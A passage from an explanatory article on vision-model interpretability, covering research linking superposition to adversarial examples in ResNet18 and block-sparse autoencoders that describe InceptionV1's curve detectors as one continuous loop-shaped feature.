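If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1 and each change by 0.1, their combined effect is 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. So many small errors rarely line up in the same direction in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can align them deliberately.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 hidden units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition.

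The real network in their study was ResNet18, not InceptionV1. They could not control or directly measure its superposition, so they used a sparse autoencoder's error as a proxy. With the same number of active features, the error was lower for versions of ResNet18 trained against stronger attacks. Attacked images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that changed the image in many small steps, but only to 128 under a weaker, single-step attack.

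These results support a link between superposition and adversarial examples, but they don't show how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute. The activations of networks trained to resist attacks might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer ways, whether or not the networks' features overlap less. If the link holds, it would help explain why feature visualization works so well on these networks, since their units would have fewer unrelated meanings.

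### One continuous curve feature

Autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction, which suits a property that is either present or absent better than one that changes continuously, such as the angle of a curve. One cluster in Gorton's group crosscoder, the variant trained on rotated and mirrored images, hinted at this, because its features for dents and corners ranged gradually from angular shapes to curved ones. An ordinary autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b separated the families much less clearly, so some of the order in the crosscoder's results comes from specifying in advance which transformations matter.

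Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and replaced single directions with blocks of several directions. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted curve photographs by hand for the original study, was one of the authors. Their method approximates an activation with a few active blocks:

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S}z_g D_g$$

where $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of numbers. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a feature is present, and its direction indicates which version of the feature it is, such as a curve at a particular angle.

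A single block in InceptionV1 was active for curves at every angle. As Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ moved around a closed loop. They then broke this loop down into waves, or harmonics:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The first harmonic, which repeats once per turn, accounted for 59% of the variation, the second for 18% and the third for 12%. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun use the second harmonic to explain why some curve units respond similarly to curves half a turn apart. Unit 359 could be another such unit if its two preferred angles are roughly opposite.

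Fel and colleagues conclude that the network has one continuous curve feature and that the many separate curve features are an artifact of the autoencoder. They confirmed that such an artifact can occur by testing artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other shapes. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. However, they built the data to match their method's assumption, so the test can't establish that InceptionV1 stores curves this way. They also found that blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did, but they tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer.

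The harmonics are also less surprising than they may seem, because any smooth loop can be written as a sum of waves, and a family of detectors that each respond to a narrow range of angles would produce several harmonics too. For this reason, Fel and colleagues compared their result with a random baseline and found it far from random. The comparison rules out a loop with no particular structure, but not an ordinary family of detectors.

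The two descriptions are compatible. The activations of the ten original curve units also trace a closed loop as a curve rotates, because each unit's activation returns to its starting value after a full turn. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the units, the autoencoder's features or the whole loop as the basic part. Those who prefer the loop can still use the older methods, because a group of autoencoder features can together reconstruct a curved shape that none of them covers alone, as Goodfire, the company behind the block method, has explained.

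If the loop is the better description, there is no definite number of missing curve detectors, because a larger autoencoder would divide the same loop into more pieces and each piece would look like a new detector. The gaps in the original family would be angles at which no single unit responds strongly, even though the layer as a whole still represents the curve.

Fel and colleagues also predict that blocks in deeper layers will represent a curve together with its position on an object, as neurons in the monkey's V4 do. The prediction is plausible because Pospisil and colleagues found single units with roughly that kind of tuning in the deeper layers of AlexNet. Researchers could test it on InceptionV1 by training blocks on mixed4a to mixed4e and showing the network the 362 shape images that physiologists used on monkeys.
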